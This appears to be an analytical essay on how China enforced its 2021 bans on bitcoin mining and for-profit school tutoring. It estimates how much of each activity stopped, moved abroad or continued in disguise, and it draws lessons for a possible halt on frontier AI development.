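Officials enforced the shutdown mainly by cutting off electricity. A mine cannot run without power, and the grid company could find heavy users in its own records. Mines that bought directly from small dams were harder to reach. By the end of September, more than three months after its first warning, Yunnan's energy authority had identified 246 small and midsize hydropower stations and told them to stop supplying miners, according to Forkast. Power cuts would be less precise against AI developers, because a data centre that trains models may also run other customers'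 services, which would stop too.

Planners could also refuse new projects, withdraw the subsidies and cheap power that some mines had obtained by posing as data centres, and use energy reviews against mines that were already running, as happened in Xinjiang.

The financial and online measures were aimed mainly at trading. On 21 June the People's Bank of China, the central bank, disclosed that it had summoned several large banks and Alipay. The central bank's *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions* shows that it wanted them to find accounts belonging to crypto exchanges and dealers and cut off their payments. The search engine Baidu and the social network Weibo blocked searches for the names of three big exchanges, but South China Morning Post's *China's bitcoin crackdown pushes miners out of Xinjiang, Qinghai* found that "Huobi download" and "is Huobi legal" still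 returned results on Baidu. These measures made it harder to sell coins inside China, but a miner could keep producing them and sell abroad.

The last lever was disciplining officials, and the best-known case is Xiao Yi's. From 2017 to 2021 he was Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, far from the main mining regions. On 13 November 2021 the Party's anti-corruption commission announced his expulsion, the first over alleged corruption linked to mining, according to Wang's *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption*. State television accused him of giving miners subsidies, capital and guaranteed electricity, CoinGeek reports. But Global Times' *Chinese official sacked for supporting virtual currency mining, abuse of power* (2021) reports that the commission also accused him of taking bribes, borrowing money improperly to launch projects and interfering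 in court cases. The bribery alone could have ended his career, so his case doesn't show what would happen to an otherwise honest official who backed a mine.

For nearly all the years Xiao supported miners, China had no national ban on mining, and the NDRC had taken the industry off its elimination list. Officials who read of his expulsion in November 2021 would have learned that courting an industry could count against them later if Beijing turned against it. This is the lack of protection Zhou describes. The expulsion came five months after the June closures, so it cannot have caused them, but Inner Mongolia's planners had put the threat to officials in writing in May.

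### Rules after the shutdown

The national rules came last, on 24 September 2021, when the NDRC published a notice signed by eleven central bodies. It banned new mines and told provinces to phase out existing ones on a timetable, with a surcharge on their electricity in the meantime. Three months after Sichuan's two-day deadline, the central government was still making rules for mines that had not closed. It also made the ban on new mines a criterion for assessing local governments' performance in saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). This gave officials a reason to keep looking for mines after the June deadlines had passed.

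In a separate notice, the People's Bank of China and nine other bodies declared businesses that deal in virtual currency illegal. Their *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* gives each provincial government overall responsibility for the risks of trading in its territory and commits central agencies to improving the technology for tracking mining. In October the NDRC said it would add mining to its list of industries to eliminate, reversing its 2019 decision.

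By November the Chinese government was warning state-owned companies to stop mining and considering higher power prices for those that defied the ban, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps*. The campaign was then five months old and had already put officials' careers at risk.

The authorities kept following up, as the inspectors in Shen and colleagues' study did. In June 2022 Shanghai gave data-centre operators until the 25th to inspect their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) sets out the penalties for breaking the pledge, including higher electricity prices and a mark on the company's public credit record.

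## How much mining stopped, moved abroad or resumed

Shanghai's demand for pledges in June 2022 suggests that its officials did not believe mining had ended. A miner who received a closure order in 2021 could switch the machines off for good, ship them abroad, or keep running them secretly in China. Switching them off reduces mining both in China and worldwide. Relocation reduces it in China, but reduces it less worldwide. Mining secretly does not reduce it at all, although it can look the same as stopping in official records.

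Anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's total hash rate from how quickly miners find new blocks of transactions. But the public record does not show where the machines are, so every national figure is also an estimate.

### How Cambridge locates miners

A small miner working alone might wait years for a reward, so most join a mining pool, which combines many miners' computing power and shares out the rewards. Miners connect to the pool's servers over the internet, so the pool can see their IP addresses, which usually reveal each connection's rough location. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains how the centre maps mining from these addresses. A few partner pools add up their hash rate (computing power) by country, and sometimes by province, and send Cambridge only the totals, which the centre scales up to the whole network. The map covers September 2019 to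 January 2022, when the partner pools held 32 to 38 per cent of the world's hash rate.

The method works only if those pools are typical and a miner's address shows where the machines are. Pools that began in China dominate the sample, though they also have many foreign customers. The addresses are a bigger problem, because a miner can connect through a virtual private network or another proxy, which hides the miner's address behind its own. In one pool's data this inflated Zhejiang province's share so visibly that the centre spread it over the other provinces. The map also puts about 3 per cent of world mining in Germany and about 2 per cent in Ireland, although the researchers know of no significant mines in either.

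Miners normally have a reason not to do this, because routing through a distant server slows the connection and a miner who announces a new block late can lose the reward. The centre therefore thinks the errors are usually modest, but expects them to grow after a shock, such as the 2021 ban, that makes miners fear discovery more than lost income.

### The two months at zero

The Cambridge map shows China with 34.3 per cent of the world's hash rate in June 2021, none in July or August, and 22.29 per cent (30.47 EH/s) in September, second only to the United States. The later figures were not yet available when the Cambridge centre first published the zero in October 2021. At that time, Mathis (2021) reported in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner* that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China.

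The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues against taking the reported zero or the rebound at face value, because miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites for so many machines within a month. The centre thinks many Chinese miners more likely kept working, using foreign proxies while they were most afraid and switching to proxies inside China as they grew more confident. CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) reaches much the same conclusion.

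The centre's figures allow a rough check on China's reported return. In August the United States had 42.74 EH/s, or 35.40 per cent of the total, so the whole network ran at about 121 EH/s. The September figures for China imply a total of about 137 EH/s. The network therefore grew by about 16 EH/s while reported Chinese mining grew by 30 EH/s. Unless miners elsewhere shut down a lot of machines that month, at least 14 EH/s of the Chinese increase must already have been running in August but counted in other countries. The rest could be machines that Chinese miners had switched back on, or more machines previously counted abroad, whose removal from other countries' totals was masked by growth there.

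The June shutdown was real. The network's total hashrate, which proxies cannot disguise, fell to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and did not get back close to its pre-ban level until 21 December, when it reached 193.64 EH/s. Single-day readings are noisy because finding blocks is partly luck, but a fall of around 70 per cent is far too large for luck to explain. George and colleagues find that the drop closely matches Cambridge's estimate of how much mining China did before the ban. Nearly every Chinese miner may have switched off in June, and a good many may have started again within weeks behind foreign addresses.

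Mining in China thus stopped almost completely, but only briefly. By January 2022 China had 21.11 per cent of a much larger network, according to the map. That is about 40 EH/s, almost the same computing power as implied by its June 2021 share.

### What the electricity figures show

Electricity use is harder to disguise than an internet address. George and colleagues compared the four main mining provinces, Xinjiang, Sichuan, Inner Mongolia and Yunnan, with the rest of China from January 2018 to July 2023. They used difference-in-differences, a method that estimates a policy's effect by comparing the change in affected places with the change in unaffected ones. If electricity use rose by 3 per cent in the other provinces and fell by 2 per cent in the mining ones, for example, the method would credit the ban with a fall of 5 percentage points. In simplified form, they estimated

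electricity use = β × (mining province, from May 2021 on) + weather + province effects + month effects + error

where β is the effect of the ban. The province effects absorb lasting differences between provinces, including their usual seasons, and the month effects absorb whatever hit the whole country at once. The full model also allows each province its own trend.

Monthly electricity use fell by 1,170 GWh in each mining province, about 5 per cent of its level before the ban. Together, the four provinces used 4,679 GWh less a month, which is 0.59 per cent of China's total and about as much as Portugal uses in a month.

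That estimate is uncertain. Its standard error is 669 GWh, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2,500 GWh per province to a small rise. A variant that puts more weight on the provinces that had behaved most like the mining provinces before the ban gives a slightly smaller fall, 1,039 GWh, with a somewhat smaller standard error. These standard errors may also be too small, because there are only four mining provinces.

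Electricity use fell by 2,867 GWh a month in Inner Mongolia, 1,738 in Yunnan and 444 in Xinjiang. The estimate for Sichuan is a rise of 354 GWh, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Sichuan had been the centre of Chinese mining every summer, so this result counts against the view that the ban ended mining. George and colleagues suggest that miners there went underground, drawing power from small dams off the main grid, and that the province enforced the ban less strictly at first. But if the dams were off the books, their power might never have appeared in the official statistics, before or after the ban. Some evidence also suggests that mining in Sichuan did decline. After the researchers adjust for new hydropower capacity, the province's fossil-fuel generation falls in the wet season, when the miners used to arrive.

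The opposite doubt applies to Inner Mongolia, which accounts for about three fifths of the net fall. George and colleagues control for the energy warnings of June 2021 to separate the mining ban from China's wider energy-saving drive, and the average fall remains. But Inner Mongolia was not among the nine provinces warned, although it too had missed earlier targets. If it also cut back its heavy industry to save energy, the method would count part of that saving as a fall in mining.

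### What moved abroad

Chinese miners owned large numbers of machines that could only be used for mining, and many sent them abroad. George and colleagues found in customs records that China's exports of mining equipment to countries with established mining industries rose by 30 per cent relative to similar electronic goods after the ban. Exports to the United States grew by about $34 million a month. Inside the United States, the equipment went mainly to states that already had many mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

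By one estimate, the ban added 21.6 EH/s to American mining, which had averaged 10.2 EH/s before it, and had little effect in the other established mining countries. This estimate depends on the Cambridge map, so it may count some Chinese miners who were only pretending to be in America. American mining was also growing quickly before the crackdown, from 15.74 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.18 EH/s in June, though the model allows for a trend.

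The electricity data do not have the first of these problems. Monthly electricity use rose by 416 GWh in each of five American mining states, and businesses, not households, accounted for the rise. Old coal plants met much of the extra demand caused by China's ban, running about 1.8 hours a day longer than before.

To measure the net effect, George and colleagues put Chinese provinces and American states into a single model. It gives a larger fall in China, 1,692 GWh per mining province, and a rise of 419 GWh per American mining state. The share of the Chinese reduction that relocation cancelled is

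(5 × 419) ÷ (4 × 1,692) ≈ 31 per cent

For fossil-fuel generation the figure is 37 per cent.

The one-third figure depends heavily on which estimate of the Chinese fall is used and whether California is counted. Against the earlier Chinese estimate of 4,679 GWh, the American rise offsets about 44 per cent. The Cambridge map shows California among the leading mining states, but George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines there and suspect that proxy servers inflate its share. Excluding California lowers the American rise to about 1,250 GWh a month across the other four states, less than a fifth of the larger Chinese fall.

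The calculation also leaves out every destination except the United States. Kazakhstan had 18.10 per cent of world hash rate in August 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, and its hash rate reached 27.31 EH/s in October. Power cuts and an internet shutdown then forced its miners to suspend work. The government also raised taxes and began to pursue unregistered mines. George and colleagues find no clear effect on mining outside the United States, but they had no monthly data on Kazakhstan's electricity use.

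Moving abroad was expensive. In October 2026 the trade outlet 算力之心, in *从中国矿场到全球棋盘*, collected the accounts of Chinese miners who had done it. Some had agreed a power price in Kazakhstan and lost it when policy changed overnight. In Ethiopia, electricity was at one point available for only about 23 per cent of each day, and the miners could not get their machines out. Others had avoided customs duties when bringing machines into Russia, then found that licensed mines would not accept them without import papers. Miners who saw these risks and stayed in China had a reason to hide their operations instead.

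George and colleagues doubt that AI companies would respond to a ban in quite the same way. A mining farm often fits in shipping containers, while an AI data centre needs advanced cooling and fast fibre connections, which are much harder to move. Computing work is easier to move than a data centre, because a company can send it to rented machines in another country. A Chinese developer under a halt might therefore move a training run abroad without exporting any chips.

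AI chips have more uses than Bitcoin mining machines. Ethereum's miners used graphics processors, general-purpose chips of the kind that also train AI models, until September 2022, when the cryptocurrency adopted a design that needs no mining. George and colleagues found that mining of other coins that run on those chips jumped at once, by roughly 30 per cent of Ethereum's lost hash rate, though the comparison is loose because each coin uses a different calculation. Bitcoin mining did not change, since its specialised machines had never been able to mine Ethereum. The owner of chips idled by an AI halt could likewise switch them to permitted work and would not need to sell them. That would lower the cost of obeying the order, but it would also leave the chips in place for anyone who wanted to break it.

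### The revival

The Cambridge map ends in January 2022. The centre has since surveyed mining firms instead, and the Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* says that strong participation by American firms probably inflated the American share. A survey is an even worse way to find illegal miners, who have little reason to answer one.

The most regular estimates now come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, an American mining-services company. The service combines mining-pool data, sales of mining machines and the spread of the software that runs on them, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). A miner who hides behind a proxy may therefore still show up in the sales figures. But Hashrate Index publishes rounded numbers without a margin of error, and outsiders cannot reproduce its estimates.

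| Estimate for China | Share of world hash rate | Hash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 13.8% | about 125 EH/s |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | about 145 EH/s |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | about 125 EH/s |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% | about 120 EH/s |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | about 115 EH/s |

China had the third-largest share of global hashrate in late 2025, behind the United States and Russia, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). CryptoQuant, another data firm, estimated China's share at 15 to 20 per cent at about the same time. The latest figure, from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), is 12.2 per cent, based on data from June 2026. It may already be out of date, because the whole network had grown back above 1,000 EH/s by November, according to Farahani's *Hashrate Index Roundup (November 9, 2026)*.

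Sales of mining machines also suggest that mining in China has rebounded. Canaan, the second-largest maker of the machines, earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024, according to a Reuters report carried in Channels Television's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). A source with direct knowledge put the share above half in the second quarter of 2025. Canaan gave several reasons for the increase, including US tariffs that had disrupted its American sales, so the change in share exaggerates the growth of Chinese demand. The 2021 ban on mining did not shut down the industry that makes the machines, and Canaan pointed out that China permits their development, manufacture and sale.

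Both individuals and companies mine where electricity is cheap, especially in Xinjiang. Duke Huang, a former miner from Sichuan, told Reuters that some of his friends had recently returned to mining. A source at a machine maker said that local governments short of money had overspent on data centres and had more power and computing capacity than they could use. Miners will buy power that would otherwise go unsold, as they did before the ban.

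TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that suppliers of mining machines described large shipments to the region during 2025, but nobody has a regional breakdown to confirm them. The outlet thinks officials tolerated mines in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as the operators kept quiet, but this is an inference by people in the trade. The NDRC and the Xinjiang government did not answer Reuters' questions.

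If the inference is right, mining revived, as it had survived before 2021, more because officials were unwilling to stop it than because they were unable to. Local governments that own or host the data centres need little searching to find the miners in them. It would also mean that Beijing could not assume a local government that obeyed in 2021 would still obey in 2025, when the inspectors had moved on and the budget was tighter. AI data centres left idle by a halt would offer local governments the same temptation.

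### The Xinjiang closures of December 2025

In December 2025 the authorities acted against mining in Xinjiang, but early accounts exaggerated the result. Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, wrote on social media on 13 December that mines there faced new scrutiny. Two days later he said the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day and at least 400,000 machines in China had shut down. ForkLog (2025) relayed claims that between 200,000 and 400,000 machines had shut down. Some people in the industry blamed the November Reuters report for drawing Beijing's attention.

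TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* checked the claim against the hash rate each pool reported. The steepest falls were at Foundry and Luxor, which serve mainly North American miners and lost about 200 EH/s between them as cold weather led to power cuts in parts of the United States. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s together, which matches Kong's figure, but they have customers all over the world. By 17 December the combined total was only about 20 EH/s below its earlier level. SpiderPool, the only large pool that had not recovered by 18 December, was also down about 20 EH/s and may have had many customers in Xinjiang.

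The lower figure is much better supported. Hashrate Index's estimate for China also fell by 20 EH/s between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, although Philpot still repeats the 400,000-machine figure in the accompanying text. Both estimates use pool data, so they are not fully independent.

TheEnergyMag adds that some Xinjiang miners may have switched off during the inspections and restarted afterwards. If so, the inspections stopped more machines than the lasting loss implies, but some of them for only a few days. Litecoin, a smaller currency, lost about a fifth of its hash rate that Monday and had not recovered when the article appeared, so the inspections may have affected its miners more.

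China's estimated hash rate has kept falling since then. Philpot attributes this to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang, and attributes the fall across the whole network to low mining revenue after the price of bitcoin halved. The two causes are hard to separate. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, China lost about 4 per cent of its hash rate, while the United States, where the government was not ordering mines to close, lost about 8 per cent. But over the full year American mining grew by 7 per cent and Chinese mining shrank by 8 per cent, which suggests that enforcement had some effect.

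### Comparing the power

Power use is a better measure of how much of the old industry has come back than hash rate, which is a poor guide because mining machines have become far more efficient. The published figures allow a rough comparison.

The average month has 730 hours, so the fall in electricity use that George and colleagues estimate converts to

4,679 GWh ÷ 730 hours ≈ 6.4 GW

of continuous power. The power that Chinese miners use now depends on the efficiency of their machines, which engineers measure in joules per terahash, the energy needed for a trillion calculations. Philpot gives 14 to 17 joules for modern machines and 25 or more for older ones. Hidden miners with very cheap power can afford to keep older machines running, so 20 to 30 joules is a reasonable guess for the average. One exahash is a million terahashes, and one joule per second is a watt, so 115 EH/s needs

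115 million TH/s × 20 J/TH = 2.3 GW

at the efficient end of the range and about 3.5 GW at the other. If most of the machines were modern, at 15 joules, the answer would be 1.7 GW. None of these figures includes cooling.

On these numbers, mining in China in 2026 draws between a third and a little over half as much power as the ban appears to have saved. This is not the share of the old industry that has returned, because the 6.4 GW is an estimated average reduction over the two years after the ban, not the total that miners used before it. It excludes any mines that stayed open in those provinces, while the 2026 figure may include some of them. The saving is also very uncertain. The larger estimate in the joint model, 1,692 GWh per province, would make it 9.3 GW, while the 95 per cent interval around the smaller estimate includes zero.

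The comparison does show that China still has a sizeable mining industry, even if Hashrate Index is wrong by a factor of two. Its raw computing power may be greater than before the ban. Cambridge's figures imply a world network of about 149 EH/s in January 2021, and George and colleagues put China's share at over half before the ban, so Chinese miners ran roughly 75 to 100 EH/s. Today's 115 EH/s is a much smaller share of the world's mining and probably uses much less electricity.

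That is still a partial success for a government that wanted to save power, but it would be closer to a failure for one trying to halt frontier AI, because the danger would depend on what the hidden machines could compute. Better chips would let a secret project do more each year with the same electricity. Hidden AI work on this scale would be harder to spread out than mining, however, because a large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, while mining divides easily among thousands of scattered sites.

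## Closing companies: the end of for-profit school tutoring

Once the leadership wanted the tutoring companies closed, officials could find them with little searching. The companies had to be visible to parents. They had classrooms with street addresses, advertised heavily and collected fees in advance. Crypto miners who defied the 2021 ban, by contrast, could connect through a foreign server and keep their machines running.

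### The text of 24 July 2021

The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the double reduction policy as *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021). It covers the nine years of compulsory schooling, from primary through junior middle school. Much of it concerns the schools themselves, which had to limit homework and offer supervised activities until roughly the end of the working day.

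The text made teaching school subjects hardly viable as a business by changing the conditions for it, but it did not order every tutoring company to close.

Article 13 barred local authorities from approving new companies to teach school subjects to these children, and required existing ones to register as non-profit organisations. Online companies, which until then had only filed a record with the authorities, now needed approval, and any that failed to get it would lose their internet licence. Tutoring companies could not list on a stock market, and listed companies could not buy their assets or raise money there to invest in them. Foreign investors could not hold stakes in tutoring companies, even indirectly.

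The limits on teaching hours did as much damage. Article 14 barred companies from teaching school subjects on weekends, public holidays and school vacations, which left weekday evenings. Under article 15, online lessons could last no more than 30 minutes and had to end by 9 p.m. One mother told Lang, a student journalist in Hong Kong, that she had cancelled her son's Chinese and mathematics lessons because the agency could no longer teach on weekends.

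The policy first required price caps in nine pilot cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, and the education ministry said in a question-and-answer statement that the rest of the country would follow. By February 2022 every province had set guide prices, which the ministry said were more than 40 per cent below the old rates.

All of this depended on a definition of school subjects, which the ministry supplied five days later. Zhong's *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy* lists mathematics, foreign languages, history, geography and the sciences as school subjects, and places sport, art, music and practical activities such as information technology outside the definition. Companies could still profit from teaching the second group.

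### The warnings

The government had tried milder rules before. In 2018 it told tutoring companies to register and to keep their lessons in line with the school curriculum, but enforcement was weak, according to Zhong. In 2021 the ministry explained that the consequences for companies that broke the rules had been too light.

The signals became stronger in 2021. In January the education minister, Chen Baosheng, called for a vigorous clean-up of the industry, according to Han Kun, a Chinese law firm. Xi criticised the sector in March. In early May market regulators inspected Zuoyebang and Yuanfudao, two online companies backed by Alibaba and Tencent respectively, and then 13 others, including New Oriental. On 1 June they fined the 15 companies a total of 36.5 million yuan, as Wang (2021) reports in *15 tutoring institutions fined for market violations*. The average fine, about 2.4 million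 yuan, was trivial for the larger companies.

On 15 June the education ministry set up a department to supervise tutoring, which an office within its basic education department had previously done. The new department had authority over lesson content, tutors' qualifications and fees, and would guide law enforcement and handle major violations, according to Caixin's *China Sets Up Department to Supervise Tutoring Industry* (2021). Having permanent staff with this one task made the policy less likely to fade, as campaigns usually do.

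Even then, informed people underestimated what was coming. Zou (2021) reports in *New department to regulate tutoring* that Xiong Bingqi, who directs an education research institute in Beijing, said the new department did not mean the authorities wanted to ban the industry. But a reform committee under Xi had already approved the double reduction text on 21 May, the same day Liu He's committee called for action against bitcoin mining. Companies knew for months that rules would tighten, but the public signs did not show how far.

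### How many closed, and who counted

The ministry's new department and the minister himself published the national figures.

| Date of announcement | Centres teaching in person | Online companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 124,000 | 263 |
| 21 December 2021 | about 20,000 | about 42 |
| 28 February 2022 | 9,728 | 34 |
| 28 October 2022 | about 5,000 | 34 |

The December numbers are calculated from the percentages in China Daily's *Over 80% of tutoring firms quit business* (2021), assuming the ministry used the same starting point throughout. The February figures come from *Number of tutoring institutions plummets* (Zou 2022), and the October figures come from a report by the minister, Huai Jinpeng, to the national legislature.

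The ministry's figure for the fall in tutoring centres included those that had "switched to other fields of business" rather than closed. In the city of Nantong, one of the nine pilots, three centres were left by late December 2021, while 491 had closed and 271 had switched, according to *New rules ease burden on school students* (Zou 2022). More than a third of Nantong's centres survived in some form. Beijing started more slowly. Its education commission reported that registered centres had fallen from 1,428 to 545 by mid-November 2021, though it had also shut 1,016 unlicensed ones, according to Global Times' *Beijing’s offline curriculum-related tutoring units decrease by 61.8% following ‘double reduction’ policy* (2021).

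The local officials who reported closures were also under orders to produce them. Under the July text, superiors evaluate county governments partly on their progress on double reduction, and the city of Jinhua in Zhejiang ranked its counties and districts on it every month. This gave officials a reason to overstate their results.

Company registrations, which local education bureaus do not control, are the best outside evidence that the contraction was real. In *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared cities by their number of school-age children, expecting the ban to hit hardest where there were more children to teach. After July 2021, new registrations of tutoring firms fell steeply and dissolutions surged, with the largest changes in the cities with the most children.

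Their estimates also suggest what kind of contraction it was. For every 10,000 additional children, a city had 0.4 fewer new firms a month and 0.03 more dissolutions. Scaled up to roughly 150 million children, that is

0.4 × 15,000 = 6,000 fewer new firms a month

0.03 × 15,000 = 450 more dissolutions a month

or fewer than 7,000 extra dissolutions between July 2021 and October 2022, when the ministry counted some 119,000 centres as gone. The scaling is crude. A comparison between cities misses any shock that hit them all equally, and one firm could own many centres. But a firm can also give up teaching mathematics without dissolving, and the size of the gap makes it likely that many did.

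### New Oriental, TAL and Scholar

All 25 tutoring companies listed on stock markets at home or abroad had stopped teaching school subjects to primary and middle school pupils by February 2022, according to the ministry. The largest companies' accounts show how they did it.

New Oriental was the biggest private education company in China. Its founder, Yu Minhong, wrote that in 2021 the company dismissed 60,000 employees and spent nearly 20 billion yuan, around $3 billion, on refunding parents, severance pay and cancelling leases. Its shares lost 90 per cent of their value. It had 1,669 schools and learning centres in May 2021 and reported 744 a year later.

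Its online subsidiary Koolearn stopped teaching children up to grade nine in November 2021. Koolearn had sold 1.87 million school-age course enrolments in the preceding six months, slightly more than in the same period a year earlier, though parents may have bought many of them before the July text appeared. It also gave up senior high school courses, which the text had restricted but not banned.

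New Oriental survived because it had cash and could teach other things. It still held about $4.2 billion at the end of May 2022, after absorbing most of the cost of the closures. For the quarter to November 2022, it reported to investors 477,000 enrolments in non-academic classes and 108,000 paying users of its "intelligent learning system and devices". Koolearn turned to selling farm produce in live broadcasts on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Its brand there, Dongfang Zhenxuan, soon had tens of millions of subscribers and members.

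TAL Education Group, the other giant, also stopped teaching school subjects up to grade nine by its deadline. Its revenue fell 84 per cent, from $1,384.9 million in the quarter to May 2021 to $224.0 million in the same quarter of 2022. It kept its remaining lines of business and now describes its lessons as mainly "enrichment" programmes, plus some academic subjects in and out of China.

Scholar Education Group, a smaller company listed in Hong Kong, fared better. Its revenue halved to 402 million yuan in 2022, but it went from a loss of 27 million yuan to a profit of 54 million while launching non-academic courses, according to its *Annual Report 2022*. Halting a company's main product need not destroy the company, even when that product brought in most of its revenue.

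### Why the companies obeyed

Tutoring companies had licences and addresses, which made defiance difficult. Officials could withdraw a permit to teach, an internet licence or a registration, and parents could report a centre on the hotlines that the July text required every locality to open. The authorities also took control of the fees that parents paid in advance. The education ministry and five other agencies told provinces to have banks hold this money, and to finish checking every company by 15 November 2021. By February 2022 the government was supervising 13 billion yuan of these fees.

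Stock market listings further constrained the largest companies. A listed company publishes accounts every quarter, so it could hardly earn a large income from illegal lessons without disclosing it or deceiving its auditors. TAL was even more exposed because of its ownership structure. It is a Cayman Islands company with shares in New York, and TAL Education Group's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for American regulators, states that it owned no shares in the Chinese affiliates that brought in 95.5 per cent of its revenue. It controlled them through contracts, an arrangement that investors call a variable interest entity. Beijing had long tolerated this way around its limits on foreign ownership, but TAL warned shareholders that regulators could disallow it. The July text named the arrangement and barred foreign investors from using it to hold tutoring companies.

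Penalties were heavier than those for the platform companies. For serious violations, officials could impose fines of one to five times the illegal gains and ban those responsible from education for life. A fine that grows with the gain deters better than one set at 4 per cent of sales. A company that would gain *G* by breaking the rules and faces a fine of 5*G* does better to obey once the chance of being caught passes one in five. But the ministry defined serious violations as national or cross-regional incidents, so these penalties threatened chains far more than a tutor with one classroom.

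These pressures explain why the companies obeyed so completely, but not why they did so in 2021. New Oriental and TAL already had licences, known addresses and New York listings in 2018, when the earlier rules achieved little. As with mining, the difference in 2021 was that the leadership's priorities had changed.

Large Chinese AI developers are exposed in much the same ways. Alibaba has shareholders and published accounts, and Zhipu has warned investors about its regulators much as TAL did. Closing registered suppliers might also achieve more in AI than in tutoring. Tutors could keep teaching in private homes after their companies closed, but a frontier training run needs thousands of chips, which few organisations other than large companies have. But the authorities gave the tutoring companies months to wind down, and some taught until November or later. An AI developer with that much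 notice could finish the training run that the order was meant to stop.

### Adapting and pretending

A tutoring company that switched to selling vegetables on Douyin complied with the policy, as did one that switched to calligraphy classes, provided it really taught calligraphy. The drafters of the July text expected nominal compliance, in which a company renames its academic lessons and keeps teaching them. They forbade non-academic centres to teach school subjects and banned academic classes for pre-school children under names such as "thinking training".

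Huai told the legislature in October 2022 that some tutoring firms were posing as housekeeping companies (China Daily, *Regulation on tutoring institutions to remain for all-around development*, 2022). In January 2024 the ministry still listed "variants" of classes in school subjects among its unsolved problems (Zhao, *Gains made in reducing school stress*, 2024). A mathematics school that registers as an arts centre and keeps teaching mathematics drops out of the official count just as a closed school does. The 96 per cent fall is therefore an upper limit on the share of centres that stopped tutoring, and nobody has published an estimate of how many continued in disguise.

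Huai also complained that capital had moved from academic tutoring into non-academic classes. Huang and colleagues found that arts and sports training firms shrank too, partly because the same owners often ran both kinds of business. Both claims could be true if the money went to a few large survivors such as New Oriental while small firms closed.

A school can also convert to non-profit status in name only. A non-profit school cannot pay dividends, but it can pay rent and fees to a company with the same owner. Such fees can be large. TAL's contracts with its affiliates entitled it to service fees amounting to substantially all of their net income. There is no sign that TAL used these contracts to keep illegal lessons going, but a domestic owner could write a similar one with a newly non-profit school, and an inspector would have to read the accounts to notice.

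The study devices are harder to classify. A tablet that guides a child through exercises at home has no class timetable for an inspector to check, so the limits on teaching hours don't easily apply to it. Parents may still buy it for the same reason they used to buy lessons.

A halt to frontier AI would also need a dividing line, and it would be harder to draw than the one between mathematics and music tutoring. If the order banned training runs above a certain size, developers could split one run into several smaller ones, or describe a general model as a tool for science or robotics, much as tutoring firms called themselves housekeepers. Some of those descriptions would be true, because Beijing wants AI in laboratories and factories, so inspectors would have to work out which ones were false.

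## Stopping an activity people want: tutoring after the ban

By October 2022 the ban had removed about 96 per cent of the registered centres that taught school subjects. Tutoring shrank much less. In the largest household survey, the share of pupils taking academic lessons outside school fell from 24 per cent just before the ban to 14 per cent two years later. A survey of mothers found more tutoring after the ban than before it. The two surveys can't both be right about the whole country, but both show that tutoring continued.

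### Why parents kept buying

Chinese pupils sit an entrance exam for senior high school at about 15 and the university entrance exam, the gaokao, three years later. The July 2021 policy left both in place. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a further pressure from a 2019 national plan to fill vocational schools, under which each region had to set the share of junior high graduates who could go on to academic senior high schools. The plan caused widespread anxiety, because a child who misses the academic stream at 15 loses the usual route to university.

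In *《中国教育财政家庭调查报告（2023）》导论*, the introduction to a Peking University report on household education spending, Wei (2025) traces much of the demand for tutoring to a shortage of places at good schools and universities. A family that stops tutoring while its neighbours continue puts its child at a disadvantage. Nguyen and Feng, in *After School Tutoring Persists Despite “Double-Reduction” Policy*, report that one tutoring agency used to appeal to this fear in its advertising: "Let us train your children, or we will train their competitors." Wei thinks that only more equal schools, wider access to senior high school and more places at good universities would permanently reduce the burden.

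The policy may even have increased demand for tutoring, because it cut homework while closing the tutoring companies. An earlier study of about 12,000 pupils, which Wei Yi (2024) cites in *减负政策的短期效果评估*, found that academic tutoring among primary pupils rose after the education ministry limited schoolwork in 2013, and that the rise did not fade. Parents who saw less homework in 2021 had the same reason to look for a replacement.

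### Lessons under other names

Some replacements were simple. Xinmin Evening News (2023) reports that parents of children in one class would set up a chat group without the teacher, hire a tutor together and meet somewhere out of sight, which officials call "crowdfunded private tutoring". It also lists "high-end housekeeping" and study tours among the labels for lessons held in office buildings and apartment blocks. In Shanghai, Bloomberg (2023) found a company that used pamphlets to advertise its mathematics class as "thinking" and its Chinese class as "literary linguistics", at around 300 to 500 yuan a session.

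Legal tutoring for senior high pupils gave tutors another kind of cover for teaching younger ones. The ban on for-profit tutoring applies only up to the end of compulsory schooling, and in March 2025 more than 6,000 centres were still legally teaching senior high pupils, over 2,000 of them for profit, according to Liu and colleagues. A centre that is allowed to teach 16-year-olds already has the rooms and teachers to take 15-year-olds illegally.

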